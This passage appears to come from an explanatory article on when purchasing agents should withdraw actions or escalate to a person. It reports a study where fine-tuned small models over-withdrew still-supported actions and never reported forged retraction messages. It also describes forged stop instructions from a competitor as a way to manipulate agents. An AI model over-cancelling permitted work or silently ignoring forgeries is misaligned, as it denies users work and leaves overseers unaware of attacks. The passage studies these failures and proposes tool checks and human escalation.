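New evidence can't lift an order to stop or restore a permission that someone has withdrawn.

Stopping the agent is easier than restarting it, which is reasonable for actions it hasn't taken yet. The same rule would be bad for cancelling a purchase order that B has accepted, because cancelling is a new action with its own cost. Even when actions are only prepared, anyone who can send a plausible instruction to stop can hold up the company's purchasing.

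In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained four versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to follow these rules in invented purchasing scenarios. Without this training, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made at most 6% of the withdrawals the rules required. The trained versions made 46% to 86%, depending on the version and the test.

But the version trained on the original examples also withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had other support. It had apparently learned to withdraw any action connected to failed evidence. The other three versions' training included examples in which a second source of support survived, and they made this mistake at most once. The second set of examples also differed in other ways, and Abouzahra trained each version only once, so the cause isn't certain.

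Authority was harder to learn. In the scenarios, some permissions depended on another permission, and others stood on their own. When someone withdrew the underlying permission, the three versions with the richer training correctly suspended 26 to 41 of the 55 actions that depended on it, compared with 13 for the original version. But these three versions kept only 6 to 9 of the 18 independently authorised actions, while the original kept 12. They suspended more actions overall but didn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of permission.

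None of the four versions reported any of the 284 messages that the rules required them to report. An agent that ignores a forged retraction but tells nobody leaves the sender free to try again. The environment labelled each message as authentic or not, so Abouzahra didn't test whether a model can recognise a forgery without that label.

With error rates like these, a company shouldn't rely on the model to enforce the rules. Its cancellation tool can require a reference to an entry in the certifying body's register and look up that entry. The competitor's email would then be a reason to check the register and hide the note in the meantime, but it couldn't trigger a cancellation. The tool can also check whether the agent requesting a cancellation has the authority to make it. The purchasing agent may have authority over its own $20,000 order but not over the second agent's, in which case it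 should send the evidence to whoever has that authority.

### When a person should decide

Under the rules in *NAQD Env*, an agent should ask for a check if it can still obtain the missing evidence, and ask for permission if it lacks it. If nobody can recover the evidence and the action is irreversible or affects someone outside, the agent should refer the decision upwards. He and Yu have agents stop and alert an operator after a fixed number of failed attempts to resolve a contradiction between beliefs.

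A person should also make the decision if a single report would trigger many cancellations, since a false report could then do a lot of damage, or if the estimated cost of leaving a large step in place is close to that of undoing it. In the supplier case, a manager might approve cancelling both orders, while the agents handle the note and the approval without asking. The manager needs to see which steps are affected, why each step depended on the certificate and what else supports that step, what cancelling would cost, and when B plans to dispatch the goods.

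That last item matters because a decision made after dispatch is too late. The company should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers before dispatch, and name a second person to ask. In the PocketOS incident, finding someone who could order the recovery took far longer than the recovery itself.
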